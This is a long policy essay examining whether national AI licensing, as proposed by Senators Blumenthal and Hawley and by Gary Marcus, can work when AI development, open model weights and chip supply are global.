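# Blumenthal, Hawley and Gary Marcus on whether national AI licensing can work when AI is global

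## AI licensing and the argument that it is futile

AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation that would require companies to get government permission before developing or releasing certain artificial intelligence systems. The government could attach conditions, such as safety testing, and could withdraw permission. The idea reached the United States Congress in 2023 and almost immediately met the objection that it was futile. According to this objection, a license required by only one country would achieve nothing, because companies and researchers build AI in many countries and a finished system can cross borders as easily as any other computer file.

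Three men who argued for some form of government control of AI in 2023 had to address the argument that national licensing is futile because AI is global. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was its ranking Republican. On September 8, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), the two announced a short outline for legislation, with a licensing regime among its main goals. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies, had testified to the subcommittee on May 16. He wanted a safety review before any system reached the mass public. According to the U.S. Senate record of that hearing, he said he had stopped writing mostly about technical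 questions in February, after Microsoft kept its chatbot Sydney on the market despite obvious problems.

None of the three published a systematic answer to the futility objection. Their replies are scattered across hearings, letters, bills and essays, and the three did not always agree.

### What a license adds to the right to sue

In May, Hawley was doubtful about a new agency because, he said, agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they oversee. He suggested lawsuits instead, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Congress would create a federal right of action so that anyone harmed by generative AI could take the company to court.

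Liability law works after the fact. Somebody has to suffer a harm, find out who is responsible, prove that the product caused it and then wait for a judgment. Marcus said that litigation can take a decade or more. He also thought existing law had gaps. A foreign actor might put out billions of pieces of misinformation, and the law has no settled way of handling misinformation on that scale. He did not want to rule out lawsuits. Hawley replied that the threat of a suit influences companies before any harm occurs, and he asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion. He had a point, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But the threat deters a company only to the extent that a victim is likely to trace the harm to it and win.

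A company that needs a license must satisfy a regulator before it can put its product on the market. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared this to nuclear power, where a company can't simply decide to build a plant. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, which would put a company's whole business at risk, not just the cost of one lost case. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a license that depends at least partly on the results of required tests. They doubt that a simple version would suit the most advanced models, partly because the product is hard to define. The essay *AI Regulation* treats licensing separately from disclosure, registration and auditing, which a government can require without claiming the power to refuse permission in advance.

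By September, Hawley had backed a framework with both a license and a right to sue. A developer abroad with no American assets can ignore an American court judgment about as easily as an American licensing rule, so anyone who thinks the futility objection is decisive against licenses should also worry about liability.

### Training, release and weights

At the subcommittee's hearing of September 12, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, tried to clarify what "licensing AI" would mean. He asked whether a company would need the license to train a model to a certain level of capability, to sell access to it, or to buy and deploy it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the official record of the hearing.

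To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it while a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs improve. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips. If training required a license, a company would need one before it had made anything. If only release required one, the company could train and experiment in-house and would need a license only when it wanted to offer the result to other people.

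Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Ossoff that an AI license should mostly be a license to deploy. He compared it to aircraft certification, in which Boeing builds a plane and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies it before United Airlines can fly it. Smith would also require developers to tell an oversight body when a big training run began and ended. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had gone further in May and suggested licensing both development and release above some threshold of capability. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) made the senators' own proposal sound closer to Altman's, describing it as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies.

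A model's weights are the numbers produced by training. Together with the software that runs them, they make a working model. Most of the expense is in training, and copying the weights afterward costs almost nothing. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Customers then send in text and get text back, but never hold the model itself. Alternatively, the developer can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. Meta's Llama was a well-known example in 2023. Witnesses at the hearings generally used the looser term "open source."

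Revoking a license is less effective once a model's weights are public. When a model runs only on a company's servers, the company can comply by shutting down the service. After the weights are released, the developer cannot disable the copies other people have downloaded.

The gaps in a national rule also depend on whether it licenses training or release. A training license applies only to developers who train within the country's reach, but it takes effect before there are any weights to steal or post. A release license can cover foreign companies that want American customers, wherever they trained their models, though it comes too late for weights that have already leaked.

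### The four claims in the objection

The objection came up at both hearings, usually in a sentence or two and often from people who wanted regulation. Their remarks contain four separate claims.

One argument that licensing is futile is that rivals abroad will build the same systems whatever Washington does. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, raised it with Marcus in May. Durbin said Congress might create a great American agency with authority over American corporations, but it "doesn't have a thing to do with what's going to bombard us" from outside. Marcus replied by calling for an international body. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said AI was "exploding" globally, and Graham told Altman that no scheme would be quite right without something to deal with China. Blumenthal accepted the premise too, saying "The world won't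 wait," though he was arguing against a six-month pause in AI development, not against licenses.

A different argument is that AI is too easy to copy, and it would hold even if every capable developer were American. Booker told Marcus that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, whose chips most of the industry uses for training, used the same image in September. Dally (2023) supported it in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* by noting that researchers publish AI algorithms openly, developers have open-sourced many foundational models, and anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. In the hearing he added that the parameters, or weights, of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive. This is true of a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights need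 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

Ossoff had prompted that answer by asking about a model built to help a fairly unskilled person make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The finished model would be portable and might run on an offline device. He asked how regulation could work without international law and a degree of internet surveillance that seemed inconceivable. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, agreed that there were limits to what anyone could know. He feared that a government trying to track the entire chain of AI would create unprecedented surveillance and still fail. Smith had already raised the case of an academic's small open-source model that does four things well, compared with GPT-4's 10,000, but one of the four helps create the next pandemic virus. A license required only for the biggest models would not cover it.

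Dally raised the risk of relocation when he told Ossoff that it would be hard to regulate the creation of models because "if people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else." The concern is that the rule itself would drive developers out, and the country would lose both the industry and its authority over it. This differs from the point about rivals, who are already abroad. The relocation claim has much more force against a license to train than against a license to release, because a company that moved its laboratory abroad to avoid a training license would still need a release license to sell to Americans. Dally partly conceded this when he said that a government could effectively regulate use and deployment.

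The last claim is that governments cannot restrict any input to AI. They can control some technologies through a chokepoint, an input made by so few suppliers that controlling them controls everyone who depends on it. Dally denied that AI had one. He said that "no nation, and certainly no company" controlled such a point, and that buyers who could not get American chips would get chips from somebody else. This matters because a government that could ration an essential input would have some power over foreign rivals and over developers who had moved abroad.

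The industry's own witnesses also disagreed about this claim. Altman had told Durbin in May that the United States had a workable path to setting international standards because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive processors and American power over the companies involved. Dally's employer, Nvidia, had an obvious interest in the matter because it would lose customers under tighter export controls. The Biden administration had begun blocking sales of some high-performance chips to China the previous October. Dally may still be right, but without figures on what the competing chips could do, his testimony is weak evidence on this point.

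### From "incomplete" to "pointless"

None of these four people concluded that a national license would be useless. Durbin said he hoped Congress would create the agency. Booker called it unacceptable for Congress to do nothing, and pointed to the several federal agencies that regulate cars. Ossoff was asking how to draft a law. Even Dally said in his written testimony that AI services in high-risk sectors "should" be licensed (at the hearing he said "could"), while insisting that safe AI needed the cooperation of every major power "or it will not be effective." Published critics were blunter. Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict model licensing would probably be ineffective or counterproductive.

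If all four claims are true, they support the conclusion that a national license will cover only some of the developers who matter. Calling the license "pointless" also requires assuming that a rule covering only some developers brings no benefit, which speakers rarely state.

A little algebra shows how strong that premise is. Let *s* be the share of expected harm that comes from developers the license covers, *e* the fraction of that harm the license prevents, and *r* the fraction of the prevented harm that comes back through systems outside the license. The license then reduces total expected harm by the fraction *s* × *e* × (1 − *r*). With invented figures of 60%, 30% and 50%, the reduction is 9%, which is modest but not negligible. Foreign rivals lower *s*. Copied weights lower *s* and raise *r*. Relocation caused by the license lowers *s* further, and could even increase total harm if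 developers became more careless after leaving. Without a chokepoint, the government has one fewer way to fix these problems. But the license is futile only if the covered developers cause practically no harm, the license fails even with them, or everything it prevents happens anyway by another route.

Whether *r* is close to one depends on the kind of harm. It may well be in Ossoff's weapons case, since a determined attacker needs only one capable model and will use whichever is available. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Marcus's opening statement in May, which described a different kind of harm. One chatbot had invented a sexual-harassment accusation against a law professor. Another had given a person posing as a 13-year-old girl advice on deceiving her parents so that she could travel with a man of 31. Those harms come from products that many ordinary people use, so an unlicensed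 foreign model cancels the benefit of fixing those products only to the extent that their users switch to it.

### Futility and cost

A separate complaint is that licensing would do more harm than good. On the day of the May hearing, the libertarian magazine Reason published *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, which criticized the two agencies that senators and witnesses had praised as models. The article argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had regulated nuclear power nearly out of existence, leading to more pollution and more deaths, and that the Food and Drug Administration was the reason a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to reach a patient. It said a similar agency for AI would deny people large benefits "while providing precious little extra safety."

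That argument doesn't depend on foreign developers. It would still apply if the whole world had one government and nobody could copy a file. It also requires different evidence, about how long reviews take and what people lose while they wait. The article provides little of this evidence. It has no estimate for AI, and the 12 to 15 years include laboratory work that would take a long time under any regulator.

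The two complaints are in tension, because Reason's examples are of rules that are too strict, whereas the futility objection describes a rule that developers can avoid. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make both complaints in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, where they also argue that restricting who may build advanced models benefits only incumbents. A critic can consistently hold both views if the license heavily burdens law-abiding American firms, especially small ones, and barely affects anyone else. Marcus shared part of that concern. When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked the May witnesses what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, with rules so burdensome that only the big players could comply.

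## Gary Marcus's proposal for safety review before mass release

Under Marcus's proposal, small developers would face few demands, because scrutiny would rise with the number of people a release could reach. He summarized the proposal in May, when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. According to the U.S. Senate record, Marcus asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before widespread deployment, an agency that would keep monitoring products and could "call things back," and public funding for research into more trustworthy AI. Four weeks later, Marcus (2023) gave the senators the details in *Replies to Senate Queries*.

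### From registration to recall

A group releasing a system on a small scale for research would have to do little more than register it. Marcus did not specify in writing how many users a small-scale release could have. At the hearing, he had said that a company could deploy a system to a million people or 10 million, but that 100 million was too many without outside review.

Before a large release, a company would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that its system is safe enough for a stated use. Marcus told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the company would have to explain why the benefits outweigh the harms "in order to get that license." Outside experts would judge the case and could demand more data or safeguards. He compared the process to clinical trials and academic peer review, both of which put the burden of proof on the applicant.

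After release, auditors would check the system for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and the agency could recall it. Marcus also wanted to require "licensing and watermarking" of all deployed generative systems so that people could trace harm to its source. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a system's output that identifies the system. Licensing in this sense serves more to identify a system than to permit its release, and it would help with one weakness of lawsuits, the difficulty of finding out who is responsible. But this depends on developers complying. A foreign propagandist would choose an unmarked system, and someone running a downloaded model can often remove the watermark.

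The FDA comparison shows how a release license can reach foreign developers. A Swiss or Indian drugmaker needs FDA approval to sell a new drug to Americans, and people still consider the agency useful even though drugs are also developed abroad. An AI license would be harder to enforce at the border, because customs officers can stop a shipment of pills but not a model sent over the internet.

Drug trials also test one substance for one condition, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. Marcus's own example shows the difficulty. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT, an outside developer had built Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a model use the internet and work with source code. Marcus said it frightened him, and that an outside agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product. Reviewers examining the plugins could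 not have tested Auto-GPT, because it did not exist yet. Its developer might also have counted as a small researcher who only needed to register. Regulators would have to catch such cases at the monitoring stage.

### The genies still in their bottles

When Booker said that nobody could put the genie back, Marcus answered that "there are more genies yet to come, from more bottles." He gave self-improving machines as an example and told Blumenthal that much greater self-improvement might arrive in two years or in twenty.

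He was right that people can't copy a model that nobody has built, so the spread of one generation of models doesn't settle whether a government can review the next. A rule that arrives late still applies to everything released after it. But the argument assumes that the next important system will come from a developer the regulator can reach. In July 2026, in *China has all but caught up*, Marcus described one that did not, an open-weight model called Kimi K3 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced. He considered it largely on a par with the best American models. The reply to Booker is only about as strong as licensed developers' lead over everyone else, and by Marcus's account that lead had almost gone.

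### Research and release

Marcus had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. When Hawley asked whether he endorsed the pause, Marcus said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally." He wanted a moratorium on deployment until companies had good safety cases. Blumenthal then warned that adversaries would keep moving, and Marcus distinguished research, "which surely we need to do to keep pace with our foreign rivals," from deployment on a massive scale.

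Requiring review only before mass release is Marcus's best answer to the futility objection. An American laboratory could still train any model it wanted, so the rule would give a Chinese competitor no direct head start in research and give the laboratory little reason to move abroad. But a slow review would delay the sales that partly fund research, and companies also learn from their users. Altman told the same hearing that OpenAI released imperfect systems early because contact with the world was the only way he had seen to reach a good outcome. Marcus's scheme leaves room for that, since a release to a million users would still provide plenty of contact.

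A safety review before release comes too late if a model's weights have already been stolen, and it doesn't cover a dangerous system that a company uses only internally.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000. It would harm 10 people at a million users and 1,000 at 100 million. If the company pauses at a million and fixes the fault, it spares 990 people. But somebody has to notice the 10 cases and connect them, which is why the audits and tracing matter. The pause is less useful for rarer faults. A fault that harms one user in 10 million has only about a 10% chance of harming anyone among the first million, yet it would harm about 10 people at 100 million.

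Staged release suits hosted products because the company can cap the number of accounts, watch what happens and change the model for everyone at once. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't limit downloads to a million while it waits for complaints.

Harm from deliberate misuse also doesn't scale with the number of users the way harm from accidents does. Someone who wants help making a pathogen may be among the first thousand users, and will look for the fault that ordinary users meet by chance. One success could harm far more people than ever used the model. The safety case could still help if testing before release revealed the dangerous ability and reviewers refused the release, but this protection covers only models that developers submit.

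### One agency for the world

Marcus conceded the most to Durbin, saying that an international regime had to involve "the whole world and not just the U.S., to work properly." He thought companies might support one because they would not want to train a separate expensive model for each of 190 countries, or for Missouri and California. When Durbin asked how an international body would get its authority, Marcus said the question was probably over his pay grade.

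Marcus had been working on the idea before the hearing. In April 2023 he and Reuel published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in The Economist. A passage reprinted by Communications of the ACM called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency, with governments, companies, academics and nonprofits working together on technical and governance solutions. The Decoder reported that one of their models was the International Civil Aviation Organization, which advises states. Such advice cannot stop an AI release. Marcus seems to have recognized this problem, because in slides for a 2023 talk at the International Monetary Fund he also proposed a national agency for each country and noted that a voluntary international one might not be enough in the long run.

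Critics feared the agency would be too strong. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned of a government that could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. That criticism applies more to an agency that can inspect and punish than to the collaborative nonprofit in the Economist essay. But an agency strong enough to satisfy Durbin would need some of those powers, so the concern can't be dismissed just because the first version was mild.

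The argument about 190 models is weaker than it sounds. National AI laws were a patchwork, and Marcus told Fox News, in *Do we need a UN for AI?*, that 37 countries had passed such laws in the previous year without coordination. But companies can meet many local rules by changing a model's filters or instructions, without training a new one. A company that dislikes 190 rulebooks may also lobby for a single weak one, and a developer that gives its weights away doesn't need to please 190 regulators. Durbin had asked about systems arriving from outside American jurisdiction, and Marcus mostly discussed the interests of companies that want to obey the law.

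In the same exchange, Marcus called for a cabinet-level American agency rather than concluding that the United States should wait, and said he would like the country to lead the international effort. Later in 2023, he wrote in *A CERN for AI* that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, had joined others in backing review before deployment, licensing and international governance. Their support made the proposal more credible but did not solve the diplomatic problem.

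### Who would write the rules

About three weeks after the hearing, Marcus returned in *Two models of AI oversight* to the risk he had warned Welch about, regulatory capture, in which governments make rules that "entrench the incumbents whilst doing too little for humanity." He had felt uneasy in May when Vice President Kamala Harris met technology executives and hardly anyone mentioned scientists. To counter capture, he proposed including independent scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society in the discussions and requiring outside audits after release.

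Light rules for small research projects reduce one risk of regulatory capture but don't remove it. A startup whose product suddenly became popular would face the full review just as it began to threaten the large companies, which would already have compliance staff and a history with the regulator. Independent reviewers would help only if they knew the systems well, and in 2023 the companies held much of that knowledge. Marcus complained that outside scientists could not find out what data GPT-4 was trained on. The review therefore could not work without the transparency he demanded.

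By 2024 Marcus seemed more worried about Congress than about foreign developers. His book *Taming Silicon Valley* came out that September, and he told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that he had tried to keep his list of policies short but ended up with about 11. He wrote in the book that the single best thing Congress could do was create an empowered, nimble agency. He said senators would not study the charts to decide whether the weight-loss drug Wegovy was safe, and they could not pass a new law for every new AI model. He did not expect Congress to create the agency soon.

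### State laws and the 2026 order

Marcus told Durbin in 2023 that different rules in different states would be costly, but two years later he defended the states' right to make them. Hester and Marcus (2025), in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees*, opposed a budget bill provision that would have overridden state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove this moratorium on state laws, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). When the idea returned that November, Marcus (2025), in *Mayday the White House is attempting to circumvent Congress*, called a moratorium "a terrible idea," especially without a coherent federal response.

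Marcus still disliked patchworks of state laws. *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any* (Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques, 2026) criticized the one that had formed. In *US AI policy is a clumsy mess*, written about that essay, Marcus put the number of enacted laws at roughly 150 and said the lack of a coherent policy was bad for businesses and consumers. His position is consistent if state rules are a second-best option while there are no good federal ones. The same reasoning supports a national license while there is no international regime, and it answers Durbin better than the argument about 190 models.

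On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models before release. That day Marcus, in *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, called it "very much along" the lines of the first suggestion he had given Kennedy. The order only partly resembled that suggestion, since NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quoted a clause that barred interpreting the testing framework as authorizing mandatory licensing. Less than two weeks later, in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, Marcus still considered the order a step in the right direction but said the testing was too weak, because companies could ignore it, and too narrow, because it focused on cybersecurity. Just Security published a more hopeful analysis, in which the government's planned benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities could later support a mandatory review.

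The Commerce Department then issued an export-control order that, by Marcus's account, effectively shut down Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. He thought officials had panicked after Amazon showed them that users could get around Fable's safeguards, a weakness he said essentially every such model shares. He called the action arbitrary, but repeated that government must examine new systems before their mass release. The episode is evidence against the broadest form of the futility objection, since one national government took two leading hosted models off the market almost overnight. It also supports the Cato Institute's (2026) criticism that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies out of political favor. Marcus's safeguards against industry capture would not necessarily protect a company from the White House.

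### Marcus on open weights

In January 2025, after advances by the Chinese company DeepSeek, Marcus asked in a Fortune (2025) essay how China had caught up so quickly. ArnoldIT's *What Happens When Understanding Technology Is Shallow?* (2025) quotes his suggestion that Congress investigate one possible reason, Meta's decision to open-source its language models. He asked whether the United States would still have had a lead if Meta had kept them closed.

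By July 2026 Marcus had given up on closing open-source models. In his essay on Kimi K3, he wrote that outlawing open source would not work because "the cat is already out of the bag" and the models would survive on the dark web and in countries without a ban. He also opposed banning Chinese models or using regulation to shield American companies from competition, since either would raise prices and slow innovation. He now preferred to treat AI as a global public good, and he floated outlawing *closed* source, alongside a deal with China. Developers would have to share weights, architectures and training data with accredited scientists and research organizations.

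That would give independent reviewers the access he had wanted since 2023, although each additional holder of the weights could leak them. It is also a large change from asking whether Meta should have released its models at all.

His two positions of that summer are hard to combine. If Chinese models had to pass an American review before mass release, a refusal would amount to the kind of ban he opposed. If they were exempt, only American companies would face review, and their customers could switch to Chinese models. One possible solution would be to make whoever offers a model to the public on a large scale responsible for passing the review, wherever the model's weights came from. An American company that wanted to serve Kimi K3 to 100 million people would then have to submit the safety case itself, without Moonshot's help. Someone who downloaded the model and ran it on their own machines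 would still not be covered.

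## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the problem of foreign developers

Blumenthal and Hawley paired their license with export controls, which are legal limits on supplying specified goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people. The controls gave them a way to affect foreign developers who had no interest in American rules, something Marcus's proposal mostly lacked. Their framework was only a five-paragraph outline. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023.

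### The five parts

The first part is a license for companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to AGORA's archived copy of the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Applicants would have to register information about their models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. An independent oversight body would run the system and report on AI's economic effects. It could audit applicants and work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general. The senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, to limit the regulatory capture that Hawley had predicted in May.

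Marcus would have required review once a product reached a large number of people. The senators' license requirement depended on the kind of model or its use, so a company with a GPT-4-class model and ten customers would need a license. Their outline would require a testing program, but it doesn't specify what result a model must achieve or mention refusing or revoking a license. CSET, a Georgetown research center, commented that licensing firms properly would first require defining the safety problems and harms those firms had to reduce.

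The second part would let the oversight body and private citizens hold AI companies liable for harms such as breaches of privacy. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. The fourth part would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. The fifth would give people notice when AI makes important decisions about them and a right to human review, and would strictly limit generative AI involving children.

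Under the third part, Congress would use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to limit transfers of advanced models, hardware and other technology to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights. A license sets conditions on companies that want to operate legally in the United States, while export controls make it harder for a foreign rival to build a competing model. Neither would stop an unlicensed model from reaching the United States over the internet. The outline refers to "companies" without mentioning nationality, so a Chinese company with American customers might need a license too, but a bill would have to make that clear.

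### Pauses and resources

In May, Blumenthal objected to a six-month pause but accepted some rules that might slow American companies. He said "Safeguards and protections, yes," and objected only to "a flat stop sign," according to the U.S. Senate record. How much a license differs from a pause depends on how fast the regulator works. A two-year review would in effect pause a model for two years.

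A fast review needs a well-staffed regulator. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, told the May witnesses that Congress could create 10 new agencies, but that without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them." He said you could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and that this was true of the FDA and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Marcus and Altman had recommended as models. This problem would exist even if no other country were developing AI. The framework didn't say how the oversight body would recruit experts or pay for them.

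### The 737 MAX

At the September 12 hearing, Smith told Ossoff that a license to deploy AI could combine industry standards, national regulation and international coordination, as civil aviation had since the 1940s. Ossoff asked how this could work without international law. Smith expected coordination to come at first from like-minded governments, more than from global governance. Blumenthal later returned to aviation. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, he said that after Boeing's 737 MAX crashed, airlines around the world looked to the United States for the redesign and the approval. He thought the United States could lead by example on AI too, though he admitted that Europe was ahead on social media and that Americans were following.

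The comparison shows that one country's approval can matter abroad without a world government. Other regulators save work by relying on a review they trust, and manufacturers want a single design they can sell everywhere.

But the 737 MAX is an awkward example of American leadership. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the Federal Aviation Administration did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again. Other countries had followed the FAA because they trusted it, and they stopped when they no longer did. The episode is better evidence for national licensing in general, since China could ban an American plane from its airspace without another country's approval.

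It could do so because an airliner is large, has to land at an airport and needs parts from its manufacturer. Model weights have none of these features. Airlines also want safe planes as much as regulators do, while someone planning a cyberattack may prefer the model that no regulator would approve. Aviation is therefore a reasonable guide to how countries might coordinate rules for commercial AI products, but a poor guide to controlling deliberate misuse.

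### Nuclear technology and chips

Blumenthal's second comparison was with nuclear power. The United States cooperates on nuclear safety with other countries, including some adversaries, while doing everything it can to stop American companies from helping Chinese or Russian nuclear programs. It limits sales of "chokepoint technologies," such as those for enriching uranium. Blumenthal called the Biden administration's October 2022 chip restrictions a first step toward doing the same for AI.

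He was right that cooperation and denial can coexist. Two governments might share a method for testing whether a model helps make biological weapons, even if one refuses to sell chips to the other. The nuclear comparison is weaker on the technology itself. Every bomb needs its own supply of scarce enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas a developer who has used thousands of chips to train a large model can then copy the weights for almost nothing. Controls on chips therefore have to work before training finishes, or else limit how many people the finished model can serve.

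Dally replied that AI, unlike nuclear technology, had no chokepoint. He had granted earlier that American chips might be the most efficient and the easiest to use, but he now argued that export controls could destroy that lead, which the controls themselves depended on. Programmers write software for whichever chip is standard. If the controls pushed buyers toward chips from, say, Singapore, programmers would start writing for those, and Singapore would come to lead the industry.

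Dally conceded that governments could effectively regulate use and deployment, which means much of the framework could still work. The oversight body could require testing before release, and the rules on disclosure and liability don't depend on who controls chips. He recommended strict rules where a mistake has serious consequences, such as for a model that determines a medical procedure, and light ones for a model that controls a building's temperature. But his concession doesn't solve the problem of the offline device Ossoff had asked about, because a government can regulate only the uses it can find.

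### What Huawei can supply

The evidence since 2023 mostly contradicts Dally on the supply of chips for training. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor that supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's computing resources, expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as the Chinese company Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. It expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying these ratios puts the total computing power of Nvidia's chips at roughly 200 times that of Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

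The suppliers are so few and so far ahead that they form a chokepoint. But Dally was right that no single nation controls it, because the United States needs South Korea's cooperation on memory and help from Taiwan and the Netherlands to make the chips themselves.

The largest data centers show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model that researchers use as a standard unit. Epoch puts that at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site doesn't show a country's total computing power, but a developer training a very large model would want as many chips as possible in one place.

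Yet 7% of the largest site is a lot of computing. A common outside estimate is that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ per second, and large training runs might achieve 30% of that. At this rate, 81,000 of them would need about 10 days:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 820,000 seconds

The framework cited GPT-4 as its example of a model that should require a license. If Huawei's chips could sustain this performance, a single Chinese site could train an equivalent model in under two weeks. The chokepoint holds back developers trying to match the largest American training runs, but it no longer stops them from reaching GPT-4's level, which worried the senators in 2023.

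Dally's warning has more support when it comes to running finished models, which engineers call inference. DeepSeek released the software behind its model services in October 2026, and TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported that it worked with both kinds of chips. In December, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) covered the release of the code DeepSeek uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that most such software had long favored Nvidia. By publishing its own, DeepSeek made it cheaper for other companies to switch away from Nvidia, the process Dally had warned about.

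Inference is easier to move to new chips than training. A company can divide users' requests among many machines, and a crash loses only a few answers. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results constantly for weeks, so one fault can delay all of them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. It adds that they can train on domestic chips at extra cost when they have to.

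Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, export controls make training in China slower and more expensive but can't prevent it.

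American policy also affects the size of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those sales would matter much less if Chinese companies could easily buy equivalent chips from somebody else, as Dally predicted.

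Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 despite a shortage of chips, and Marcus considered it roughly equal to the best American models. A shortage limits how many large experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, but it gives little protection against someone who needs only one capable model, as in Ossoff's weapons example.

### Knowing the customer

A Chinese company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them. Blumenthal pointed out in September that most AI companies rent computing power from cloud providers. He wanted know-your-customer rules, which would require providers to verify who was using their machines, to stop companies from evading export controls this way. He said a provider "leasing out a supercomputer" must not have China's military, the People's Liberation Army, as its customer.

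Smith said that banks had worked under such rules for 30 years and that the rules, though imperfect, had done a lot of good against terrorist and criminal uses of money. A cloud provider has one advantage over a bank in that a job occupying thousands of chips for weeks is hard to overlook. But front companies are a problem for both, and an American rule would not automatically bind a foreign provider. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States still needs such a scheme to enforce its existing policies and to learn how buyers get around them.

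Smith also suggested a way to extend American conditions abroad. The government could let Nvidia sell chips to a country it had doubts about if a trusted, licensed company ran the data center, checked its customers and blocked certain uses. A foreign developer would then have to accept some American rules to get computing power. This is a better answer to the futility objection than hoping other countries will copy American law, because it gives them a reason to comply. However, it works only while American chips are much better than the alternatives. Microsoft would also benefit from a rule that favored trusted cloud companies.

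### "Somebody else will"

Smith argued that a company or a country had to be clear about how it wanted its technology used, even if Dally was right that a buyer refused by Nvidia could get an equivalent chip elsewhere. Saying he would "channel what Senator Hawley often voices," he described the attitude that if we don't provide something, somebody else will, so we needn't worry about it. If Microsoft turned down a sale that would help a customer abuse people's rights, he said, that was "the best reason in the world to lose some business."

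Those were Smith's words. Hawley did not make the argument at the hearing, and when Blumenthal invited him to speak at the end, he said he had nothing further.

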